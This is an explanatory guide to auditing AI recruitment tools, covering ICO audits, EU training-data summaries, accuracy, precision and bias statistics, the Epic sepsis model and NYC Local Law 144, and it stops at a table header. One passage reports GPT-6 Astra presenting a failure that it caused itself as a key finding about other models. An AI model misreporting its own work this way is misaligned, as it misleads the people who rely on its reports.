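The ICO's audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024, and it published the results in November 2024. Its auditors examined companies that make tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. They read policies and documents such as system specifications, and interviewed privacy and technical staff. The ICO covered the same areas at each company. It excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data. It made 296 recommendations and issued 42 advisory notes. The report usually describes frequency with words such as "most" and "several", so readers can't calculate how common each problem was.

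Almost all the companies had trained and tested their tools on candidate information they already held from recruiters. Many could not show that this reuse was compatible with the original purpose. Most kept training and test data apart, for example by tagging each record or using separate databases.

The exception was a company that had built a large database of profiles from job networking sites and data vendors, and split all of it at random into training, testing and validation sets. The auditors could not tell how the company kept the sets separate in practice. They concluded only that the tool might have been trained on its own test data, in which case problems with accuracy or bias could have gone unnoticed. A search for duplicates might have settled the question, but the methods the ICO lists are interviews and document reviews.

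A company that appears to be the same one kept most of its database indefinitely. It stated publicly that it kept profiles for a year, but the year started again whenever a profile changed. An auditor who had read only the privacy policy would have found a sensible retention period. The company had also bought data in bulk without checking where the seller got them.

Several tools guessed people's gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The companies usually wanted the guesses to check for bias, but the ICO concluded that they were not accurate enough for that. Andrea, for example, is usually a woman's name in Germany and a man's in Italy. The guesses also worked only for broad categories. Candidates often did not know that the tools were guessing these characteristics. One company let recruiters filter candidates by them, which the ICO considered unlikely to be fair.

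The companies may have since fixed the problems described in these findings. The ICO has since turned to employers, and more than 30 spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers using automation were probably letting it make decisions without meaningful human involvement, which requires more safeguards than the ICO saw. The ICO says this work was neither an audit nor an investigation. It also published draft guidance and wrote to 16 organisations, according to its *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

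Heaton reports that by October 2026, ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, including by explaining more clearly how they use it in training. The ICO also asked for evidence about AI agents by 20 November. The evidence will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

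### When nobody can see the training data

The vendor may have built its tool on a foundation model, which another company trained on a very broad range of data for others to adapt. In that case, the employer cannot see the training data, and the vendor probably can't either, so an auditor cannot trace the data, search them for duplicates, compare them with the applicants or relabel them.

EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The EU's AI Office has enforced this since August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers must list large public data sets and describe the content they scraped from the internet, naming the top 10% of domains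 by amount of content. Small companies may name fewer. Developers must also disclose whether they used data from their own users or the output of other AI models.

Developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources or identify individual works. They give the amount of text, images or other material only in one of three very broad ranges. They must list private data sets from third parties only if those data sets are publicly known to exist. The Commission hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model to assess how diverse its data are. For the CV-screening tool, a summary might show that the developer scraped a job networking site, but not how many CVs were in the data, who wrote them, or whether the vendor's test CVs were among them.

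Published summaries vary in quality. Blankvoort and colleagues devised 242 measures for grading them, and found only five summaries to grade in January 2026. By late 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, of which 64 had been graded. Small European developers such as Pleias did best. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, had a D+ for usefulness. The lab found no summary for another 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, needed one. The grades reflect how well people could use a summary to exercise their rights, so an auditor may not be able to judge even from an A+ summary whether the data suit recruitment.

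Article 10 may not help much either. For high-risk systems developed without training a model, it covers only the test data. A vendor that only writes instructions for a model it has bought could try to argue that this exception applies.

An auditor can still apply the usual tests to the CVs the vendor used to adapt the model, the vendor's instructions to the model and the vendor's test set. Recent applications help with the duplicate problem, because a CV written after training ended cannot have been in the training data. To rely on this, the auditor needs the model's exact version and the date its training ended. The auditor can also give the model the first half of an older test CV. If the model reproduces the rest word for word, that CV was probably in its training data, but if it doesn't, the auditor has learned very little. A contractual promise that the developer used its data lawfully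 lets the vendor sue if the promise is false, but it comes from an interested party.

A test on recent, representative applicants is a better way to judge whether a hiring tool suits its use than a description of the billions of web pages in its training data, because the test directly measures what the employer cares about. The make-up of the data can still help the auditor decide which applicants to test most carefully. But testing a model's outputs cannot establish whether its developer had the right to use the training data.

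The auditor can therefore report on the vendor's own data and on how the tool performed for the applicants in the test. They must not conclude that the foundation model's training data were lawful, correct or representative. If the vendor advertises a tool "trained on fully licensed, unbiased data", the auditor should report that claim as undecidable and name the missing records, even if the tool did well in every test.

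## How accuracy was tested

Suppose the vendor advertises its CV-screening tool as "90% accurate". An auditor cannot test this claim, because it leaves out the task, the population, the measure, the comparison, the uncertainty and the version of the tool.

An auditor could check a more detailed claim. For example, the vendor might state that in June, version 4 of the tool agreed with a panel of experienced recruiters about who deserved an interview in 90% of 385 applications, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points either way. The vendor would also state that the applications were randomly sampled from all those submitted to this employer, and that a tool that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel on 72% of them.

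### Accuracy, precision, recall and calibration

The 72% comes from the mix of applicants. Suppose the panel would consider 2,800 of a month's 10,000 applicants suitable, and the tool recommends 3,000 people as follows:

| | Suitable, according to the panel | Unsuitable, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 2,400 | 600 |
| Not recommended | 400 | 6,600 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which is (2,400 + 6,600) / 10,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of recommended people who are suitable, which is 2,400 / 3,000, or 80%. Recall is the share of suitable people whom the tool recommends, which is 2,400 / 2,800, or about 86%. A tool that rejected everybody would have a recall of zero but an accuracy of 72%, because 7,200 of the 10,000 applicants are unsuitable.

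The measures can move in opposite directions. After the vendor's update, the tool recommends 4,000 people. If 2,600 of them are suitable, recall rises to 93%, but precision falls to 65% and accuracy to 84%. The vendor's 90% figure no longer describes the tool in use. An employer that struggles to fill vacancies might prefer the new version, while one with too few interviewers might not, so the system owner has to decide which mistakes matter more.

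Calibration is how closely a tool's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If the tool gives 100 applicants a 70% chance of being suitable, about 70 of them should be. A badly calibrated tool can still rank applicants in the right order, but it will mislead a recruiter who interviews everyone above 70%.

### How many cases a test needs

For a random sample, the number of cases needed to estimate accuracy with 95% confidence is roughly

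n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

where p is the expected accuracy and E is the margin of error. With p = 0.9 and E = 0.03, this gives 384.2, so the auditor needs 385 cases. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many. The total number of applications makes little difference once it is much larger than the sample.

A sample of 385 may still be too small for the other measures. It would include only about 116 applicants the tool recommended, so the margin of error for a precision of 80% would be about 7 percentage points either way. An auditor who cares mainly about precision should sample extra recommended applicants.

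Auditors need a different calculation for rare failures. Suppose an auditor tests 300 random applications and the tool never recommends an applicant who lacks a legally required licence. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean almost 100 mistakes in 10,000 applications. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

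All these figures assume that the auditor draws the cases at random. If the vendor chose 385 CVs that it knew the tool could read, the formula would give the same margin of error, but that margin would not apply to the tool's accuracy on the CVs of the employer's applicants. The margin also doesn't account for mistakes in the reference answers.

### Why the pass mark comes before the results

In a summary of the ICO's audits of recruitment tool vendors, Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* (2025) notes that there appeared to be no standard measure of accuracy or threshold, and that one vendor's standard was "at least better than random". The employer therefore has to choose its own threshold, and should do so before anyone sees the results.

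A tool that is less accurate than the pass mark requires can still pass by luck. If its true accuracy is 87% and the pass mark is 90%, it has about a 4% chance of passing a test on 385 random cases. If the vendor runs ten such tests on fresh samples and reports the best one, the chance of at least one pass rises to about a third. Switching to a measure that gives a higher score, or dropping difficult cases after seeing the scores, also makes a pass more likely.

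A test plan should fix the version of the tool, the source of the cases, the measure, the reference answers, the exclusions and the pass mark. It should also state whether the pass mark applies to the measured score or to the lower end of the margin of error. If the employer wants to be confident that accuracy is at least 90%, the tool has to score about 93% on 385 cases. The best evidence of the plan's date is a copy that the employer or the auditor received before testing began.

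*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that detect failures of AI agents, compares some of these methods with a fixed bar of 0.70. The researchers chose the comparisons for one data set before scoring. They chose those for another after looking at the scores, so they label those results exploratory. An auditor should treat results from a vendor's late additions to a test plan as exploratory too.

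Exclusions deserve particular attention because even reasonable ones can remove many difficult cases. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic Systems sells to hospitals, predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed this advice when they tested that version at four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of the patients with sepsis from the test.

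### Independent testing and the Epic sepsis model

Developers know which cases their system handles badly, and they have reasons to stop testing once it passes. The testers should therefore be people who did not develop the system and whose pay does not depend on its release, and they should keep the test cases from the developers. An auditor can check reporting lines and the list of people who had access to the test set.

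The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows why hospitals wanted outside tests. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A common measure of such models is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

An external validation of Epic's sepsis model in 2021 found an AUROC of 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases (33% recall), and nearly nine in ten of its alerts were false alarms (12% precision). Epic's own studies at three sites had found an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three external studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65.

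The gap does not prove that Epic tested dishonestly. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor and because its developers had compared it with non-clinical labels. A model that uses antibiotic orders can appear to predict sepsis when a doctor already suspects it. External results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

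Epic's figures for the second version held up better. The company reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. But each site had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many patients or give its staff far too many alerts.

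Even with the right cut-off, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. This is the precision when each hospital visit counts once. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If each score counts separately and sepsis must follow within four hours, precision drops to 2% to 4%. Both ranges are correct, so a claim about accuracy has to include the unit of counting.

### Re-running the test

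The auditor should repeat at least some of the vendor's test, partly because a report can contain simple errors, such as a result from an older version or a spreadsheet that left out some cases. The auditor draws 60 cases at random from the vendor's test set, runs them through the version the vendor tested and compares the answers with those in the report. As with the lineage records, if all 60 match, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the recorded answers are wrong.

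Good records make a test easy to repeat. Zhao published a script that re-runs part of *CatchBench* with every software component fixed at a particular version. The script reproduced the full output exactly, and scoring the 1,187 cases takes about a second.

An exact match confirms the calculation, but the test cases or reference answers may still be faulty, so the auditor also needs some cases that the vendor has never seen. For the CV-screening tool, the employer's recent applications are the obvious source. If the tool scores 90% on the vendor's cases and 78% on 385 of the employer's, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The auditor would then look for causes such as memorised CVs or a different mix of jobs.

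### When the right answer is someone's opinion

People supply the reference answers for the fresh applications. In the relabelling example, two experienced recruiters agreed on only 80 of 100 CVs. If the tool agrees with the vendor's stored labels 90% of the time, it matches those labels more closely than the recruiters matched each other. It may have learned the labellers' habits rather than how to judge applicants well. An auditor should report how often the recruiters agreed alongside the tool's accuracy, because readers need each figure to interpret the other.

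Using the majority vote of three recruiters reduces the influence of any one person's quirks. The auditor can also calculate accuracy separately for the CVs on which all three agreed, because a mistake on one of these is more worrying than a mistake on a CV that divided the panel.

Panel members must not see the tool's scores before they decide, or they may follow them. Wong and colleagues faced a similar problem because their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert from the model could have prompted those orders, which would make the model look more accurate. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the new version, which makes a large effect less likely. The definition also left out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated, so the study could not count them as cases the model missed.

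Employers also don't learn whether the people they turn down were suitable, but they can estimate how many were by interviewing a few of them anyway. Suppose an employer interviews 100 applicants chosen at random from the 7,000 whom the tool did not recommend that month, and finds six suitable. This suggests that the tool passed over about 420 suitable people, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 870. The interviews are expensive, but the employer cannot test recall from its ordinary hiring records alone.

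### Pooled scores and weak comparisons

One part of *CatchBench* tests whether a method can flag capabilities that an AI agent does not need. It covers 1,187 agent configurations from six sources, each listing what the agent may do, such as send email or delete files. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. A single average score can hide large differences between kinds of case.

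Zhao's re-run compared a scanner made of five simple rules with a trivial method that flags everything:

| Source of configurations | Flag everything | Five-rule scanner |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| crewai | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| sweagent | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| mcp | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| injecagent | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| All six pooled | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The pooled score of 0.654 describes only mcp well, and there the scanner did slightly worse than flagging everything. The score for flagging everything varies widely because some sources have a far higher share of unnecessary capabilities than others. A score of 0.644 on mcp is therefore a worse result than 0.411 on n8n, as comparison with the middle column shows.

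The scanner's best result, 0.961 on injecagent, is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues found that in this source, the capability an agent needs always comes first in the list. A rule based only on position identifies all 510 unnecessary capabilities without error, so a high score there may reflect how the data was assembled. The same could happen with CVs if all the suitable ones in the vendor's test set came from one customer and shared its file format. An auditor can check for such shortcuts by testing whether file type, length or date alone predicts the label.

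A method can also look better than it is when it is compared with a weak alternative. In another part of the benchmark, Zhao and colleagues predicted which runs of a coding agent would fail. Information about how the agent's steps depended on each other appeared to improve AUROC by 0.147 over a simple calculation from the size of the run. The improvement disappeared when they allowed the effect of size to follow a curve instead of a straight line. For the CV-screening tool, beating a rule that rejects everybody proves very little. A fairer comparison would be with a rule that recommends anyone with the required qualification and two years' experience, or with the recruiters' own choices before the employer bought the tool.

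### Benchmarks and real work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models. Vendors that build on a large language model may cite its benchmark scores as evidence for their own product. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether such scores predict how well models do the group's own work. It gave models tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees.

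Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models did Epoch's work to the employee standard. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results. Ranking at the top of the index therefore did not mean that a model could meet that standard.

In an earlier round with 11 tasks and slightly older models, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) counted how many checklist items each piece of work satisfied (*We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a report can still earn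 checklist credit for everything else, even though its main conclusion is wrong.

Epoch's tests cover a few tasks at one organisation, so they are weak evidence about how well the same models would screen CVs. The results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably most of the time. But the tests are good evidence that a user's own tasks can reveal weaknesses that a general index doesn't show.

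Some benchmarks are flawed. Epoch also reviews other groups' benchmarks. In October it announced verdicts on four, verifying one and finding three flawed, while another four did not provide enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An auditor who receives a benchmark score should ask for the test cases and the grading method before giving the score any weight.

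### Systems that write their answers

Suppose the vendor adds a feature that summarises each CV. A CV can have many acceptable summaries, so the auditor cannot compare the output with a single right answer. Graders instead need a list of requirements, such as correct dates, no invented qualifications and no important omissions. Some faults should fail a summary outright. Otherwise, a summary that invents a medical degree could score 90% because the rest is correct.

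Graders can also compare the output with a professional's work. The Remote Labor Index measures how many freelance projects AI agents can complete, and human evaluators judge each result against one a paid professional produced. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the index's main figure is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. This share is easier to interpret than an average grade because it corresponds to a decision a client would make.

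Expert graders are slow and expensive, so many developers use a second AI model as a judge. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that existing AI judges show bias, low robustness and disagreement with experts, especially in specialised fields. The auditor therefore needs to know an AI judge's error rates before relying on it.

To measure the judge's error rates, human experts grade a random sample of the summaries it graded, without seeing its verdicts. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the summaries that the experts consider good and 30% of those they consider bad. If 80% of all summaries are good, the judge will pass 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 82%, which is close to the true share. But if a new version of the tool produces 60% good summaries, the judge will pass 69%, a drop of 13 points when the true share fell by 20.

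The auditor can correct for this if the error rates are known:

true share = (share passed − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30)

For the new version, this gives (0.69 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 60%. The correction works only while the judge makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rate, so the experts have to repeat the comparison when the tool or the judge changes. A judge that uses the same model as the tool may also miss the same errors.

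The judge must also have played no part in producing the reference answers. For three sources in *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues used AI models to label the unnecessary capabilities, and accepted a label only when two models agreed. Either of these models would automatically have perfect recall when tested against those labels, so the researchers tested a different one. That model reached an F1 of 0.695, against 0.648 for the scanner on the same cases. They still caution that models from different companies may share preferences.

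Repeated runs matter because a generative system can give different answers to the same CV. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time in each of five runs. If the errors fall at random, it is right all five times for only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of applicants. If it always fails on the same people, the figure is 90%. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the first, many applicants' results depend on which run is used. The auditor should report both average accuracy and the share of applicants the tool gets right in every run. Five runs on 77 CVs also can't replace a test on 385 different CVs, because repeating a CV adds no information about other applicants.

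When NIST announced its draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), followed in August 2026 and covers a wider range of tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method that organisations use to design an assessment around their own goals. The AI system goes through a series of "events", which produce data on what the organisation wants to measure.

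For the CV-screening tool, one event might be a blind comparison with a panel of recruiters, and another might test how recruiters use the summaries. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". Epoch's results and the variation between hospitals both support this approach. However, two organisations may design very different tests and get results that nobody can compare. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October, and NIST may still change it.

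### Whether a deployer can afford it

A basic test takes less time than a small employer might expect, and it doesn't require a research programme. If two recruiters each spend five minutes on each of 385 CVs, the work takes about 64 hours. An employer that receives 10,000 applications a month can probably spare that once a year and after a major update. With 100 CVs, the work takes about 17 hours, and the margin of error at 90% accuracy grows to about 6 points. The employer could still discover that a tool advertised as 90% accurate is right only 70% of the time.

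Customers of the same vendor can also share the work of designing a test. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study used the same method, ran the analysis separately at each site and pooled the results without exchanging patient data. Employers could do the same with their applicants' CVs. The differences between the hospitals suggest that each employer would still need to check its own results.

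The objection is stronger for an employer that receives only 50 applications a year. Even if it checks every one and finds the tool 90% accurate, that estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points for future applicants, and collecting enough cases to narrow it could take years. The employer may have to rely on tests at similar companies and have a recruiter read every CV. It can say that the vendor reports 90% accuracy, but has no basis for claiming that the tool is 90% accurate for its own applicants.

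## How bias was tested

A tool can agree with the panel on 90% of applicants and still make most of its mistakes about people from one group. A bias test therefore compares results between groups. The tester has to choose which results to compare, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the tool is biased.

### The main measures

Suppose the panel's opinions of the month's 10,000 applicants divide between the groups as follows:

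| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Suitable, according to the panel | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Recommended | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommended and suitable | 1,600 | 800 |

An auditor can calculate several measures from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | recommended / applicants | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Miss rate | suitable but not recommended / suitable | 11.1% | 20.0% |
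| False positive rate | unsuitable but recommended / unsuitable | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Precision | recommended and suitable / recommended | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Here it is 25 / 33.3, or 0.75. The groups' error rates differ by 8.9 percentage points for misses and 2.9 for false positives.

Calibration within groups concerns the tool's scores. Among the applicants in group g with score s, the share who are suitable should equal s:

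P(suitable | score = s, group = g) = s

Among people with a score of 70%, the outcome should occur at the same rate in both groups. Precision is a cruder check of the same kind because it combines everyone above the cut-off, whatever their score.

The tool has the same precision for both groups, but it is almost twice as likely to pass over a suitable applicant from group B as one from the other group. The vendor could truthfully advertise the equal precision, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could truthfully cite the difference in miss rates.

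### Why the measures conflict

The groups have different base rates, or shares of suitable applicants, at 30% in group A and 25% in group B. Suppose the vendor changes the tool so that it recommends a third of each group. It must then recommend 333 more people from group B, but only 200 of those not already recommended are suitable. Even if it finds all 200, which reduces the miss rate in group B to zero, precision in that group falls to 1,000 / 1,333, or 75%. The selection rates are then equal, but precision and miss rates differ between the groups.

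Better engineering would not remove the conflict. In any group, the measures obey this equation, where recall is 100% minus the miss rate:

false positive rate = recall × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

If the tool had a recall of 85% and a precision of 80% in both groups, its false positive rate would be 9.1% in group A and 7.1% in group B. A useful tool with equal recall and precision in both groups can have equal false positive rates only if the base rates are equal or it never recommends an unsuitable person. Well-calibrated scores usually lead to unequal error rates too, because more people in the group with the higher base rate will score above any cut-off.

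An auditor can't pick the correct bias measure on technical grounds, so they need the auditee's reasons for its choice. The auditee should have settled on those reasons before it saw the results. An employer worried about overlooking good people might compare miss rates, while one worried about unequal access to interviews might compare selection rates.

The base rates are the panel's opinion and may be wrong. If the panel underrates people from group B, the true base rates might be equal, and every measure in the table except the selection rate would be wrong. This is a practical reason to always report selection rates, which don't depend on anyone's view of who is suitable.

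### The employer's impact ratio

US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, under which they generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls it "merely a rule of thumb". The employer's ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.8 threshold and would have reached it with 67 more recommendations for group B.

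The ratio for the month is an exact count. To judge how the tool treats applicants like these in general, the auditor also needs a margin for chance. An approximate 95% interval is

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/b − 1/B + 1/a − 1/A))

where A and B are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and a and b are the numbers recommended. For the full month, the square root is 0.033 and the interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.80. The auditor may conclude that the tool recommended group B at a lower rate, that the ratio was below the guideline, and that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the groups. Whether the underlying ratio is below 0.8 is a closer call, since the interval ends almost exactly there.

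Suppose the vendor provides only a random sample of 1,000 applications, with the same rates (200 of 600 from group A and 100 of 400 from group B). The ratio is still 0.75, but the interval widens to about 0.61 to 0.92. Because the interval excludes 1, the auditor can say that the groups probably fare differently, but can't tell from the sample whether the tool meets the guideline. If the employer claims it does, the auditor should report the claim as undecidable and ask for the full log.

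Neither result proves discrimination. The month's figures could have come from two kinds of job:

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 1,600 of 4,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Office | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 600 of 3,000 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Both | 2,000 of 6,000 (33.3%) | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | 0.75 |

Here the tool treats the groups alike in each job, and the ratio is low only because more people from group B applied for office work, where the tool recommends fewer people. Combining jobs can also hide a low ratio in one of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) therefore recommends measuring adverse impact for each position.

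A ratio of 1 doesn't prove fairness either. The selection rates could match even if the tool chose carefully among applicants from group A and picked people from group B at random. An auditor can use the ratio to decide where to look next. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, gives the question to ask of any screening device under civil rights law: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows does not discuss the example above, but an auditor applying that question to it would ask why the tool sets a stricter standard for office jobs.

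### What New York City's Local Law 144 requires

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

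The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how to test for bias. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that only scores people, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must also state how many people the calculations leave out because their group is unknown.

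The rule's example shows why it matters to test combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Women have an impact ratio of 0.979, and no racial or ethnic group has a ratio below 0.84, but the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789. That ratio is weak evidence of bias, because the tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

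Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. A percentage is a poor way to define "too small", because it would let an auditor omit the ratio for a group of 199 among 10,000 monthly applicants, but not for a group of 3 among 100. Combining several months of data would often give a usable result.

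The required calculations leave out a good deal:

- The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.
- It doesn't require error rates, calibration or any evidence that the selected people were suitable.
- It covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.
- The median may be far from the score an employer uses. Suppose 51% of group A and 48.5% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.95. The same tool can still have a ratio of 0.75 among the top 30%, whom it recommends.
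- Auditors may pool data from several employers. The rule's example appears to merge different employers and jobs, which could hide the kind of pattern in the warehouse and office table.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What researchers found in the published audits

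For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in New York.

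The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not. Others may have used no such tool, or sent their notices by email. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer owed one, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

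Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. The tools may have been fairly unbiased, but the published audits probably had better results than the unpublished ones, because publishing a low ratio can help someone sue. Auditors in a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the study began.

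Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. Even if only a small share of all ratios are low, many audits can contain one, because a full audit has 23 ratios. With 23 comparisons, some of them for very small groups, chance alone will sometimes produce a low ratio.

They also found that in 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. One in six audit reports used test data instead of results from real applicants. In some cases, an auditor had generated the scores with a random number function, so the scores would treat every group alike on average even if the tool was biased.

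Missing group data was another common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. If x people have no recorded group, a group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The rule's example has 250 such people. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, giving them an impact ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black applicants whom the tool turned down, the ratio would be 0.51, and if it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that these people were distributed like everyone else, the share fell to 28%. The 28% figure is more realistic, but it would still leave many published ratios in doubt.

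### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of the 17 may involve the same company, and nobody has established that each was a violation.

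The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

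Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. Both work for DCI Consulting, which performs many of these audits. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so neither review could find an employer that was required to have an audit but had published none.

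The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including more technical help with reviews. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Algorithmic decisions are among the commissioner's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, and a council bill would create an AI office with a complaint portal. More capacity should make enforcement easier, but the law still lets employers judge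 whether it covers them.

Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). At the federal level, Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact law, which covers practices that create unfair barriers for a group, even unintentionally. An employer's legal exposure for the same ratio may therefore depend on where it hires and who brings the case.

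### Records of a bias test

The New York studies suggest what an auditor should request beyond the ratios themselves.

| Record | How the auditor tests it | What it leaves open |
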